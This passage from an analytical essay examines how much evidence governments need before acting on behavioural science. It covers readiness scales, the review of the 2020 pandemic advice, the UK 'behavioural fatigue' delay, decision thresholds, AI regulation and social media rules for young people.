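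Mother Jones' *The Problem With Trump Promoting “Gold Standard Science”* (2026) objects to the label "gold standard". Randomised trials are the gold standard for some questions, but they may exclude the people who most need a treatment or miss its long-term effects. An agency that treats one kind of evidence as best for every question could dismiss sound observational research on questions that no trial can answer. The article acknowledges that Trump's order doesn't prescribe a single method, but raises concerns about how agencies will interpret the phrase.

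The administration has defended the order and its oversight. Michael Kratsios, OSTP's director, wrote that people appointed to represent the public should help direct taxpayer-funded research. Kush Desai, a White House spokesman, told the Los Angeles Times that the policy would prevent political agendas from corrupting decisions, and accused critics of staying silent during the pandemic. The order gives examples of what it considers misuse under the previous administration, including guidance on reopening schools that incorporated a teachers' union's edits. It also claims that public confidence in scientists had fallen significantly. FABBS, a federation of behavioural science societies, replied in *Executive Order ‘Restoring Gold Standard Science’* (2025) that confidence was below its pre-pandemic level but had recently risen.

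Kratsios has a reasonable argument for letting elected governments set research priorities, but it doesn't answer the charge of selective use. A strict standard can distort the evidence even when officials apply it correctly to each study they test. Suppose there are 100 equally good studies of a policy, 50 in favour and 50 against, and half of each group would fail a demanding replication test. If officials test only the 50 unfavourable studies, 25 survive, and the evidence appears to favour the policy by two to one.

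The remedy is to apply the test to both sides. A statement from the National Academies recommends applying the criteria equally to scientific claims and to criticisms of them. An agency could show that it had done this by publishing its ratings of the evidence for each option, including making no change.

### One finding under three frameworks

People are often more likely to do something if they learn that most others do it. If a health ministry had wanted to use this idea to encourage distancing in April 2020, the three main frameworks would have given the idea very different ratings.

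Social norms rate extremely well under THEARI. Ruggeri, van der Linden and colleagues used them to illustrate all five levels, ending with a city's letters telling late taxpayers that most households had already paid. They considered decades of research sufficient for informed use of social norms against COVID-19, but warned that complaints about how many people are hoarding toilet paper could make hoarding seem normal.

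The idea would have reached level 3 at most on the Evidence Readiness Levels, because nobody had yet tested distancing messages in the places where they would be used, or considered with local experts what harm they might do.

A GRADE panel would probably have rated the certainty of the evidence low or very low. Many studies of norm messages are randomised trials, so the evidence starts at high. But paying a tax bill is a single private act, while keeping away from friends takes daily effort, so the panel could have deducted two levels for indirectness. It might have deducted another for publication bias in the nudge literature. It could still have made a conditional recommendation, because messages are cheap.

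These ratings differ mainly because they apply to different claims. The THEARI rating is for the general idea, wherever it has worked, while the other two are for one use of that idea in one situation. Ruggeri and colleagues later rated the pandemic advice on a similar five-level scale, using narrower claims, and the ratings were lower. Messages that appeal to social consensus reached level 3, with a small positive effect, and messages that highlight the approval of one's group reached only level 2.

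The level 3 rating shows how a single number can obscure conflicting evidence. Online experiments and surveys had found small positive effects, but a field study did not reproduce them. The reviewers based their summaries on the best studies available, and a field study counts for more than a survey. The claim seems to have got its level from the field study and its positive direction from the weaker research. An official who saw only "tested in the field, positive" would have been misled, although the reviewers' written summary explains the problem.

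The next table compares what each framework requires.

| Framework | Replication | Effect size | Transfer | Urgency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Readiness Levels | Expected by level 7, with no set number | Pilot estimate at level 6, with no minimum | Central to levels 2, 4, 7 and 8 | No faster route, but scientists can report a low level as a guess |
| THEARI | Independent replication for level 4 | No minimum | Several real settings for level 5 | No minimum level for acting |
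| GRADE | No set number, but conflicting trials lower the rating | Imprecision lowers the rating, and a very large effect can raise it | Indirectness lowers the rating | Affects the recommendation, not the rating |
| US education law | None, since one study is enough | Statistical significance, with no minimum size | None in the definition | No special rule |
| US executive order | One of several things to consider | No minimum, but officials must state the uncertainty | Covered loosely by "fitness for purpose" | Waivers on request, and agency heads decide whether it applies to national security |

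None of the five scales sets a minimum effect size before a government uses a finding, so even a top-rated finding needs the break-even calculation.

### Whether raters agree

A rating is of little use if it depends on who assigns it. The most encouraging result comes from a team that adapted NASA's scale for health and social programmes by removing the laboratory stage and distinguishing more clearly between a pilot and a real-world demonstration. Ten people then rated six real projects, and the intraclass correlation was 0.90 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 0.98). This is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between projects rather than disagreement between raters, so 1 would mean perfect agreement.

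This result is less reassuring than it seems, because with only six projects, the correlation depends heavily on how much they differed. Suppose the projects' true levels had a standard deviation of 2 (a variance of 4). An intraclass correlation of 0.90 then implies a variance of about 0.44 from disagreement, since 4/4.44 = 0.90. Policymakers often need help with projects that are much closer together. If the same raters disagreed by the same amount about projects whose true levels had a variance of 0.5, the correlation would be only 0.5/0.94, or 0.53.

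It also matters whether the figure describes one rater or a panel of ten, because few ministries will have ten people to rate each finding. If 0.90 is the reliability of the average of ten ratings, the usual formula gives 0.90/(10 − 9 × 0.90), or about 0.47, for a single rater.

For the pandemic claims, Ruggeri and colleagues report that reviewers who couldn't see one another's ratings gave the same article the same score 77.5% of the time. But more than 400 of the 518 articles, or about 77%, were laboratory or online studies, which belong at the second level. If two reviewers had each assigned that level to a random 77% of articles and spread the rest evenly across the other levels, they would have agreed about 61% of the time by chance. On that rough calculation, the reviewers achieved only about two fifths of the possible improvement over chance: (77.5 − 61)/(100 − 61) = 0.42.

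Reviewers who considered an article irrelevant to a claim didn't score it, so the 77.5% leaves out disagreements about relevance. Those may be the most important disagreements for policy. Two officials can easily agree that a study of tax letters is a field study but disagree about whether it is relevant to a virus.

### Whether ratings predict success

Raters could agree perfectly and still be wrong about which measures will work. Neither IJzerman and colleagues nor Ruggeri, van der Linden and colleagues tested whether higher-rated findings worked better in practice. The later ratings of the pandemic advice can't show whether they do, because the reviewers assigned them after the research was available.

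Higher ratings probably predict success to some degree, because a finding that has worked in several real settings has passed tests that a laboratory result hasn't, and its next setting is more likely to resemble one of the earlier ones. But nobody knows how much difference each level makes. If measures at level 7 succeed 75% of the time and those at level 3 succeed 70% of the time, the extra years of testing may not be worth it for a cheap and harmless measure. If the rates are 75% and 20%, a government that skips the testing will mostly be wasting its money.

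A government could test whether ratings predict success at fairly low cost. Before each trial, a team that already runs trials would have independent raters score the idea and would define success as an effect above the break-even point. Afterwards, it would compare the success rates of ideas with high and low ratings. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 40% and 70%, it would need about 42 ideas at each of the two rating levels. This is feasible, since the two American nudge teams that DellaVigna and Linos studied ran 126 trials between them. The team would have to try some ideas with low ratings for comparison.

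## How the pandemic recommendations of 2020 were checked afterwards

One way to find out whether readiness criteria are useful is to go back to advice that scientists gave in a crisis and see which of it was right. Researchers have done this for the April 2020 paper that started the argument about readiness. Jay Van Bavel and 41 co-authors from eight countries wrote it, and other researchers cited it more than 3,000 times in two years. According to Ruggeri and colleagues, governments explicitly used its ideas in their pandemic strategies. Its claims included these:

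- Public health messages can be effective when they come from people a particular audience trusts, such as local or religious leaders.
- Messages that emphasise the benefit to the recipient tend to be persuasive.
- "Physical distancing" is a better term than "social distancing", because people can keep in touch while they stay apart.
- Cultures used to putting freedom before security may find it harder to coordinate in a pandemic.

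### How the evaluation worked

Kai Ruggeri, who had no part in the 2020 paper, led the evaluation. His group evaluated the ten claims the paper had highlighted and five more from its main text. One of the ten had five parts, which the group counted separately, making 19 claims in all.

The evaluators searched databases and preprint servers and asked other researchers for suggestions. They found about 3,000 articles that were public before June 2022 and kept 747 after a first screening. They included preprints partly because journals might have rejected studies with null results.

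The 72 reviewers worked in two teams, one made up of 33 of the 2020 paper's authors and the other of 39 outsiders. At least two people from each team assessed every article. They first decided whether the article was relevant to the claim, then rated its level of evidence on a five-step scale from opinion to wide testing in the field. They also recorded whether the result supported the claim and whether the effect was null, small, medium or large. The reviewers unanimously rejected 186 articles as irrelevant and found 43 duplicates, which left 518 articles with at least one rating.

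Finally, the reviewers gave each claim an overall verdict based on the best studies rather than an average of all. Ruggeri and colleagues wanted to avoid a meta-analysis because many early pandemic studies were rushed and small.

When judging which evidence was "best", the reviewers gave no extra credit for causal evidence. They reasoned that policymakers don't usually give it more weight, and that doing so might have pushed aside the few field studies in favour of tidy online experiments. This choice is questionable when a claim recommends an action. An official considering whether to recruit religious leaders needs to know what will change if those leaders speak, and a correlation between trust and compliance doesn't show that.

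### What the reviewers found

Eighteen of the 19 claims had some evidence behind them, and both teams found support for 16 of those. They judged ten of the supported effects small, five medium and one large. They found no effect for the other two claims, and no claim had effects consistently in the opposite direction to the one claimed. The claim without evidence was about the term "physical distancing". None of the eight articles the reviewers read on it had tested whether the term made any difference.

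The high score of 16 out of 18, or 89%, combines claims that researchers had tested in very different ways. The table separates the claims by the best evidence available for each.

| Best evidence for the claim | Claims | Supported | No effect | Size of supported effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory or opinion only | 1 | – | – | – |
| Surveys, laboratory or online studies | 10 | 10 | 0 | 8 small, 1 medium, 1 large |
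| Tested in the field | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 small |
| Replicated in the field | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 medium |
| Widely tested in the field | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 medium |

These counts come from the published ratings of each claim. The paper's text says that 13 claims had been studied only in surveys or limited laboratory settings, but the ratings put ten in that group. The figure of 13 may cover every claim without replicated field evidence, which would include the three claims on the next step, whose field evidence had not been replicated. The main tables seem the safer guide because they give the verdicts on the claims, whereas the extended data table cited at this point in the text lists articles by claim.

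Both null verdicts were among the eight claims with field evidence, while all ten claims without it were judged supported. This pattern could easily be due to chance, since two null verdicts assigned at random to the 18 claims would both be among those eight about 18% of the time. It therefore doesn't establish that surveys and online experiments make advice look better than it is.

The results for individual claims are better evidence. Three of the claims with field evidence were that messages should emphasise benefits to the recipient, emphasise protecting others, or appeal to social consensus. For each, at least some online experiments had found a positive effect that the field research didn't confirm. The reviewers still counted the claim about consensus as supported. Counting it as a failure would make three null verdicts, all among the eight, which would happen by chance only about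 7% of the time. But that calculation treats the three as separate tests, which they probably aren't. The largest study listed for each has exactly 163,627 participants, which suggests that the same research bears on all three.

Even so, all three kinds of message would have disappointed a health ministry that had relied on the online experiments. This is a reason to be sceptical of two similar claims: that messages work better when they match the recipient's moral values, and that they work better when they mention the approval of the recipient's group. Reviewers rated both claims as supported, but based only on surveys and online experiments.

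Some results do hold up in the field. Replicated field evidence supported the advice to use trusted sources and the advice to prepare people for misinformation before they meet it, for example by giving them counterarguments in advance. These two claims and the three about messages are the only ones that describe something a government could do and have field evidence. Two of the five held up, two failed, and whether the fifth held up depends on which studies one believes.

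Five cases are far too few to establish a success rate. If two of the five succeeded, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 85%, and if three did, from about 15% to 95%. The evaluation therefore can't show whether advice based on thin evidence usually works when governments follow it.

### Objections to the evaluation

The most obvious objection is that many of the reviewers were assessing their own work, and Van Bavel was one of the evaluation's two senior authors. Ruggeri and colleagues recruited the second team because they expected this objection. Reviewers couldn't see one another's assessments, and only Ruggeri knew who was assessing which claim. The outsiders also found support for the same 16 claims, so loyalty among the original authors can't by itself explain the score. The two teams' final verdicts weren't completely separate, however, because Ruggeri assigned the articles,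 read those identified as the best evidence and followed up any differences. He reports that most of the discussion was about what counts as the "real world" and that no substantial disagreements remained.

Independent reviewers can't make a vague claim precise, however. A statement that something "can be effective" is true if it works anywhere, and several of the 19 claims were of this kind. Others were more specific, but the research didn't test the specific part:

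- The only large effect belongs to a claim that norms of helpful behaviour work better when people expect social approval and when central members of their group set an example. The available studies looked at norms in general, mostly without an experiment. People who wear masks may simply assume that others do too, which would produce the same correlation.
- One claim was that strong negative emotions make people rely on negative information and ignore numbers. No study tested all of it.
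- Another called for targeted information in marginalised communities and for partnerships with organisations they trust. The reviewers set aside the part about partnerships because it predicted nothing, and found little research on whether the targeted information worked.

All three count towards the 16. Ruggeri and colleagues acknowledge the problem and published a revised wording of each claim, often more modest than the original. They revised the claim about vaccine misinformation to cover people's intentions and added that nobody has shown an effect on actual vaccination. Even the claim about trusted sources, one of the best supported, is now limited to stronger intentions, which often don't lead to the behaviour. Their first lesson for the next crisis is to write testable claims.

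Hindsight also affected the choice of claims. The evaluators added the five claims from the main text because their subjects, such as political polarisation and vaccination, had turned out to matter during the pandemic. This made little difference to the overall score. Without those five, 13 claims had evidence, and it supported 11 of them (85%).

Many of the claims identify a topic without recommending an action, which is a more serious limitation for policymakers. The only claim in the highest category of evidence concerns cultures that put freedom before security, and a health minister can't change a country's culture quickly. Ruggeri and colleagues reply that the 2020 paper was useful because it anticipated which behaviours and obstacles would matter. That is fair, since a government that expects polarisation can look for allies in other parties early, but correctly predicting a problem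 isn't evidence that any particular response will solve it.

A success rate also doesn't account for missing advice. Ruggeri and colleagues describe encouraging results from personalised text messages and from opening more vaccination sites, but neither was among the 19 claims. Those claims were mostly about beliefs, identity and communication, and Ruggeri and colleagues now recommend that early advice in a crisis also cover practical matters such as access to healthcare.

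The set also leaves out everything behavioural scientists said elsewhere. Collins (2023), in *Behavioral science policy recommendations early in the pandemic were LARGELY CORRECT*, calls the 2020 paper sober and the review of it impressive, but objects to people who took the result as a vindication of the whole field. His main example is a column of 29 February 2020 by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who co-wrote both the 2020 paper and the evaluation. Sunstein wrote that many people were "more scared than they have any reason to be". He blamed "probability neglect", the tendency to ignore how unlikely a frightening outcome is, and relied on an experiment in which 156 students faced electric shocks. Four weeks later he argued that people couldn't be too careful.

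Ruggeri and colleagues say in their paper that they do not claim to have assessed all behavioural advice, but Collins is right that the selection matters. A peer-reviewed paper with 42 authors is likely to give more cautious advice than a newspaper column, and a minister who is short of time may well read the column first.

### Whether readiness criteria would have sorted the advice

Nobody rated the 19 claims for readiness when they were published, so any rating now is a reconstruction. Under the Evidence Readiness Levels, the whole list would have counted as educated guesses, including the advice about trusted sources, which later evidence supported. That rating would have been a fair warning, but it wouldn't have helped an official choose between the claims.

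The claim that messages about personal benefits would work was one of the failures, but it could have received a good rating under THEARI, a more lenient scale. Ruggeri and colleagues note that such messages had worked in other contexts before the pandemic. They suggest that the messages may have less effect when a threat is new, the benefits of precautions are not well established and official advice keeps changing. If so, the earlier findings did not transfer to the pandemic.

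A quick field test of the messages would probably have been the most useful criterion. Even that would have saved little, because a poster about protecting others costs almost the same as any other poster, and nobody found that these messages did harm. A sorting method would therefore have prevented little waste or harm for most of the list. It would have been much more valuable for a claim that wasn't on the list and had already influenced a decision in Britain.

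### Behavioural fatigue

The worry about "behavioural fatigue" was that if a government imposed restrictions too early, people might stop cooperating when their cooperation was most needed. This is plausible, but justifying a delay also requires an estimate of how long people will comply and some reason to think that the later weeks of compliance matter more than the early ones.

The British government published no such estimate. *Behavioral Fatigue* (Harvey, 2020) reports that no evidence emerged even after the open letter from behavioural scientists. Harvey couldn't establish where the concept of behavioural fatigue came from. He reviewed direct evidence for and against it, and indirect evidence from other fields, and concluded that the evidence was too weak to constrain policy. *The UK COVID-19 Response* reports a similar objection from behavioural scientists at the time. They accepted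 low-stakes advice on handwashing or on how to stop touching one's face, but objected to delaying a potentially life-saving lockdown because of an intuition.

Delay might have been a mistake even if the intuition was right. In a hypothetical epidemic, people obey restrictions for exactly ten weeks and then stop. Daily infections double every four days without restrictions and halve every fourteen days with them. There are 10,000 infections a day when the government has to decide whether to delay.

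If a government acts at once, infections fall to about 310 a day after ten weeks, then rise to about 1,050 a day in the week after people give up. If it waits a week, infections first climb to about 33,600 a day, then fall over ten weeks to the same 1,050. After eleven weeks, there have been about 200,000 infections in total if the government acted at once, and nearly 800,000 if it waited.

This example leaves out immunity. A government that expected most people to catch the virus might have wanted to save its restrictions for the peak, and fatigue would then matter more. But the benefit of waiting would depend heavily on whether people complied for six weeks or six months, and nobody had measured that.

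Later events don't prove that fatigue is a myth, because people may have tired of restrictions eventually. In November 2020 the World Health Organization's European office published guidance on "pandemic fatigue". Khanal, Schmidtke and colleagues (2024) went back to British survey data in *Considering the Role of Behavioural Fatigue in the COVID-19 Lockdown Debates* to examine how adherence to the lockdown guidelines related to people's capability, opportunity and motivation. Their data are cross-sectional, however, so the researchers couldn't track each person's commitment over time, which is the most direct way to look for fatigue.

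The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* concludes that the mandatory lockdown of 23 March should have come a week earlier. It cites modelling which suggests that England would then have had about 23,000 fewer deaths by 1 July. It also finds that the "Stay At Home" campaign was effective at maximising compliance during the first lockdown. If the government had introduced restrictions sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter or even unnecessary, so concern about the public's stamina was a reason to start early.

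The figure of 23,000 is an estimate of the deaths caused by the week's delay, whatever the reason for it, so it would be wrong to attribute them all to one idea about behaviour. Harvey considers the idea of fatigue at least partly responsible for the delay. In a statement published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), a witness also blames fears of fatigue, and connects them with a view of the public as too biased to reason with. But this is one witness's evidence and not a finding of the Inquiry, whose summary also points to a general lack of urgency, too little testing and misleading assurances about how well prepared the country was.

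It is also unclear who was responsible for the advice. The government had a group of independent behavioural scientists, SPI-B, which reported to its main scientific advisory body. Other behavioural and communications teams worked in the Cabinet Office and Downing Street. The Inquiry's full report, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), finds that this arrangement sometimes left nobody accountable for advice, and gives behavioural fatigue as the example. The arrangement also left SPI-B underused. The Behavioural Insights Team, which has its own reputation to protect, has since described the episode as "decision-making at odds with behavioural science".

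A readiness rating would have needed someone responsible for writing down the claim and the evidence for it before ministers relied on the claim. The epidemic modellers could have used such a statement, since any forecast of a lockdown's effect depends on how long people comply. But one of the modelling group's chairs told the Inquiry that the group's links with SPI-B were "non-existent initially". Hallett notes that a review of the swine flu response warned in July 2010 that the government wasn't making effective use of SPI-B's predecessor.

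## How much evidence an urgent decision requires

Early in the pandemic, governments had days to make decisions that depended on how people would behave, and few of the relevant findings had passed every test of replication, effect size and transfer. Waiting for better evidence would also have been a decision, and it would have done harm of its own. How much evidence a government needs before acting depends on what it would gain if the measure works, what it would lose if the measure fails, and what it would lose by waiting.

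### The decision threshold

Suppose a measure brings a benefit B if it works and does a net harm H if it doesn't, both compared with not acting. If the probability that it works is p, its expected value is pB − (1 − p)H. This is above zero when

p > H/(B + H)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, the probability above which acting is better than not acting.

For a handwashing poster, the benefit might be 10 and the harm 1, mostly printing costs. The threshold is then 1/11, or about 0.09, so the poster is worth displaying even though it will probably fail. If a ministry relies on a distancing message instead of closing restaurants, the benefit if the message works is again 10, because restaurants stay open, but the harm if it fails is 30, because people die. The threshold is then 30/40, or 0.75.

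For a measure to work, the finding behind it must be true, the effect must be large enough, and it must transfer to the new setting. Suppose a replicated finding has a 97% chance of being true. If it is true, there is a 70% chance that the effect is large enough, and if so, a 60% chance that it transfers. The probability that the measure works is then 0.97 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 41%, which is more than enough to justify the poster but much too low to justify the restaurant measure.

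Officials have to express B and H in the same units, which means weighing deaths against jobs and freedom. Rough figures are often good enough. If H, the harm of relying on the message, could be anything from 20 to 40, the threshold lies between 0.67 and 0.80, and a probability of 0.41 is too low anywhere in that range.

### The value of waiting

The threshold applies to a choice between acting now and never acting. Often the government could run a study first and act only if the measure turns out to work. This would avoid the harm of a failed measure, but the delay would lose some of the benefit of a successful one.

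Suppose the benefit B is 10, the harm H is 5, and the measure is as likely to work as to fail. Acting now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. If the government waits for a conclusive study, half the time it will learn that the measure fails and do nothing, and half the time it will introduce a working measure late. If the delay loses 30% of the benefit, waiting is worth 0.5 × 7 = 3.5, so the government should wait. If the delay loses 60%, waiting is worth 0.5 × 4 = 2.0, so it should act now.

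In general, if delay loses a share d of the benefit, acting now is better than waiting for a conclusive study when

p > H/(H + dB)

In the example, the required probability is about 0.63 if the delay loses 30% of the benefit and 0.45 if it loses 60%. If the delay loses all of the benefit, d is 1 and the formula reduces to the original threshold, which is 0.33 here. Urgency therefore lets a government act on weaker evidence, but the required probability never falls below H/(B + H). A minister who says there is no time for a study has given a reason not to wait, but still has to show that the measure is at least that likely to help.

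Real studies are never fully conclusive, which makes waiting less valuable. Suppose the study detects a working measure 80% of the time and wrongly endorses a failing one 10% of the time. With a 30% loss from delay, waiting is worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 7 − 0.5 × 0.1 × 5 = 2.55, only slightly more than acting at once.

A government can also act and learn at the same time if the measure is reversible. Suppose withdrawing a failed measure early limits the harm to 1 instead of 5. The table compares four options, again assuming even odds and a conclusive study.

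| Option | Value if delay loses 30% | Value if delay loses 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Act everywhere and never withdraw | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Wait for the study | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Start in a fifth of the country, then extend or withdraw | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| Act everywhere, then withdraw if the study shows failure | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The last option looks best, but it may be impossible. If a measure starts everywhere on the same day, researchers have no untreated group for comparison and may not be able to tell that it has failed. Ministers must also be willing to withdraw it. Staged introduction keeps a comparison group, because some regions are still waiting. But if the harm is irreversible, so that a failed measure does the full harm of 5 wherever it starts, staging is worth only 3.3 or 2.1, in each case less than the better of waiting and acting everywhere.

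### Whether a crisis leaves time for a readiness scale

IJzerman and colleagues proposed their nine levels because they feared that confident advice based on weak evidence could do harm. Lunn, the head of the government research team who objected that NASA can postpone a launch, also argued in *On the alleged unsuitability of behavioural science for fighting COVID-19* that a reliable causal claim may not settle what to do, because policy decisions depend on values, attitudes to risk and public acceptance too. In Lunn's experience, officials rarely discuss methods and instead ask whether there is time and money to gather any evidence.

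In *Behavioural science is not good enough for building rockets*, Białek, Kowal and a co-author argue that a rocket either flies or doesn't, whereas a mask campaign can save many lives by persuading a few more people. They also argue that officials who do without behavioural research will rely on intuition. Their best example is vaccination. Scientists can take the time to test a vaccine properly because people won't inject themselves with random products in the meantime. But once the vaccine exists, a government has to decide whether to make it compulsory, voluntary, or the default unless people opt out, and it can't wait until somebody has found the best method.

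When every option relies on some assumption about behaviour, the alternative to research is intuition, so research only has to be better than a guess. If a measure has a benefit (B) of 10 when it works and a harm (H) of 5 when it fails, one picked by intuition with a 40% chance of working has an expected value of 1.0, while one picked using research with a 50% chance has an expected value of 2.5. Neither choice requires evidence rated level 7.

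When the government has a better-tested measure available, a new measure should be compared with that one rather than with doing nothing. If the tested measure is certain to bring a benefit A, the new one must have a probability of working above (A + H)/(B + H), where B is its benefit if it works and H is its harm if it fails. With A at 3, the threshold for the handwashing poster rises from 0.09 to 0.36. The intuition about "behavioural fatigue" was the reason for delay, so the point that a crisis can't wait for perfect evidence counted against relying on it.

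Białek and colleagues also expect most failed measures to be harmless. In a set of 194 psychology replications that they cite, significant results in the original direction outnumbered those in the opposite direction by 25 to 1. SCORE's later ratio of about 5 to 1 is less reassuring. A measure that has no effect can also do harm, for example if a ministry keeps restaurants open because of a distancing message that changes nothing. Białek and colleagues accept that some measures backfire, but argue that those based on intuition are at least as likely to. Their example is warning labels on false news stories, which can make the unlabelled false stories more believable.

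A readiness level applies to one finding at a time, just as medical regulators assess each drug separately. Lunn observes that nobody would ask whether medical science as a whole is suitable for policy. That is a fair criticism of sweeping statements about behavioural science, but not of readiness levels.

Both sides could accept advice in which scientists say how uncertain they are. The readiness scale already allows scientists to offer a low-level finding as an educated guess, and Białek and colleagues want scientists to be cautious but still give advice. A probability would be more useful to an official than a level. A scientist might say there is a 40% chance that a message will raise mask-wearing by at least five percentage points, that it has worked online but not yet in the field, and that it has no obvious harms. The official can compare 40% with a threshold for acting, but can't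 do the same with "level 3", because nobody knows how often measures at that level succeed.

This would settle most of the argument about individual findings, but the 40% would itself be uncertain, since forecasters have been only moderately good at predicting replications. The minister also has to see the label. If an adviser shortens it to "research shows that this message works", IJzerman and colleagues' original concern still applies.

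### Who should judge the cost of error

Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. The decision threshold puts Rudner's argument about this risk into numbers. The threshold depends on B and H, which are value judgements, so deciding how much evidence is enough is also a value judgement. Jeffrey proposed that scientists report p and leave the rest to others. This has obvious appeal in a democracy, because voters can remove a minister who cares too little about lost schooling but can't remove a statistician.

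The philosopher Heather Douglas strengthened Rudner's argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). She pointed out that scientists make risky judgements well before they have a probability to report. For example, in research on whether dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, cause cancer in rats, pathologists who examined the same slides of liver tissue disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting the doubtful slides as tumours could lead to needless regulation, but leaving them out could keep people exposed to a poison. An official who later receives a probability can't see how the pathologist classified those slides.

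Ordinary statistical conventions also involve a judgement about which mistake is worse. Researchers who accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing a real effect are treating a false alarm as roughly four times as serious as a miss. That may suit researchers deciding what to investigate next, but if the question is whether a product harms children, missing a real harm could easily be the worse mistake.

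Jeffrey's proposal is still useful despite Douglas's argument. Researchers can report how much a doubtful choice changes the estimate. For instance, the probability might be 35% if they count the doubtful cases and 20% if they don't. An official with a threshold of 9% or 75% can ignore the difference, while one with a threshold of 30% needs to know about it. Researchers can't do this for every choice, because ten choices with two options each give 1,024 combinations. The estimate will therefore still reflect some of the researchers' values, but researchers can disclose the choices that matter most.

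Officials should set their threshold for evidence before they see the results. Otherwise they can demand more evidence for measures they dislike. Critics make this complaint about the American "gold standard" policy.

### Proposals to act on less evidence

Amy Orben of the University of Cambridge and Nathan Matias of Cornell University argue that research is too slow to protect people from harmful technology. Their 2025 paper in *Science* sets out what the University of Cambridge calls a "negative feedback cycle", in which companies spend too little on safety research and withhold data, so independent scientists can't produce good evidence in time. Governments struggle to regulate without that evidence, which gives companies even less reason to pay for research. The products also change weekly or even daily, so a study can be out of date before it is finished.

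Orben and Matias propose a standard of "minimum viable evidence" for starting to test a remedy. Researchers often have to show that a technology causes harm before they may test a safer design. Doing both at once would be faster, and testing a remedy can also help identify the harm. If hiding the number of likes improved teenagers' mood, for example, that would be some evidence that the numbers had been making it worse. Panels of affected people, members of the public or experts in a "science court" would set the threshold. They would require less evidence if a company obstructed independent research and kept its own safety tests secret.

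A small trial requires little evidence to justify it, because it does little harm if the remedy fails and it produces information. Imposing the same remedy on a whole country requires much more evidence.

The rule about obstructive companies is harder to defend. A company may withhold data because it has found something alarming, in which case the estimated probability of harm should rise, but it may also be protecting its users' privacy or its trade secrets. If the remedy does harm, users will suffer as well as the company. A fine for withholding data would give companies a similar incentive to share it without exposing anyone to a poorly supported measure.

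Orben and Matias also want registries where the public can report harms, like those for polluted waterways. These could quickly alert researchers to a new danger, but they would provide poor evidence of its cause. Nearly all teenagers have smartphones, so nearly every depressed teenager in such a registry would own one, whether or not phones cause depression.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that industries have repeatedly used demands for more evidence to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and opponents of climate policy said much the same in 1990. The paper also argues that the available evidence on AI is biased, because companies disclose it selectively, fund many of the researchers, and leave hard-to-measure harms largely unstudied.

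"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. The paper accepts that a lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules. It argues that this is not a good reason to postpone process rules, because measures such as registering AI models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers help produce the missing evidence. It lists 15 such measures.

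This distinction is sensible because process rules usually have a low H. Opponents say that the 15 measures would burden developers and could lead to heavier regulation later. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest developers have already promised to take the most demanding measures, and that stricter rules would follow only if the new information persuaded policymakers. The first reply is weaker because a legal duty is a heavier burden than a voluntary promise, which a company can drop, and because Casper and colleagues don't estimate what compliance would cost.

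The historical argument also has a selection problem, because it uses only cases where the danger was real: tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. Judging whether a demand for evidence is a warning sign also requires counting the cases where a fear proved unfounded and waiting prevented a mistake. If companies resisted regulation nine times in ten whether or not their product was dangerous, their resistance would not be evidence of danger.

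The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, one of the main papers that Casper and colleagues criticise, calls for a high standard of evidence when policy is "highly committal", which most process rules are not.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, compared how much evidence companies and other groups cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information about AI. Comments from universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as business comments of the same length, and those from civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many. Tran and colleagues think this conflicts with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy, which they suspect may be a delaying tactic. Their data can't establish a motive, though, because they counted citations, not requests for delay.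 Trade associations cited 1.7 times as many sources as businesses did, so some companies may leave the references to their association.

### The evidence on young people and social media

In May 2025 a group of 14 British researchers, led by Orben, completed a study of how to find out whether social media and smartphones harm young people. The group included Andrew Przybylski, who had helped lead the 2020 argument for readiness levels. The UK government's *Feasibility Study of Methods and Data to Understand the Impact of Smartphones* (2025), published in January 2026, included a review of seven earlier reviews on time spent on social media and adolescents' mental health. Only one of the seven was high quality.

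Adolescents who spent more time on social media reported slightly poorer mental health, and this correlation was consistent. It could mean that social media harms them, that unhappy teenagers use it more, or that something else, such as poverty, affects both. Some studies that followed people over time suggested that heavier use came first, but their results varied. The researchers found no experiment that had reduced healthy adolescents' time on social media to see whether their mental health improved.

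These conclusions are about average effects across the population. The researchers didn't dispute that some children had suffered serious harm online, including sexual exploitation and bullying. They warned that a policy based on a wrong diagnosis might be ineffective, restrict young people's rights and distract from other causes, but also that harm could accumulate while governments waited for better evidence. To get answers within two or three years, they recommended randomised trials and studies of natural experiments, which are changes that happen anyway, such as a new law.

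The World Health Organization had faced similarly poor evidence in 2019, when it advised parents to keep babies away from screens and to limit children aged two to three to an hour a day. It saw possible benefits from less sedentary screen time and found no evidence that reducing it did harm. In effect, it treated H as close to zero, so weak evidence was enough. A legal ban for teenagers has a higher H. In a British survey that the feasibility study cites, 68% of those aged 8 to 17 said social media made them feel closer to their friends all or most of the time.

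### What governments decided

Australia passed its law before the British researchers finished. Since 10 December 2025, major platforms there have had to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. Internazionale's *I divieti contro i social media funzionano?* (2026) reports that the law originally aimed to protect young people's mental health by reducing the damage from cyberbullying and harmful content.

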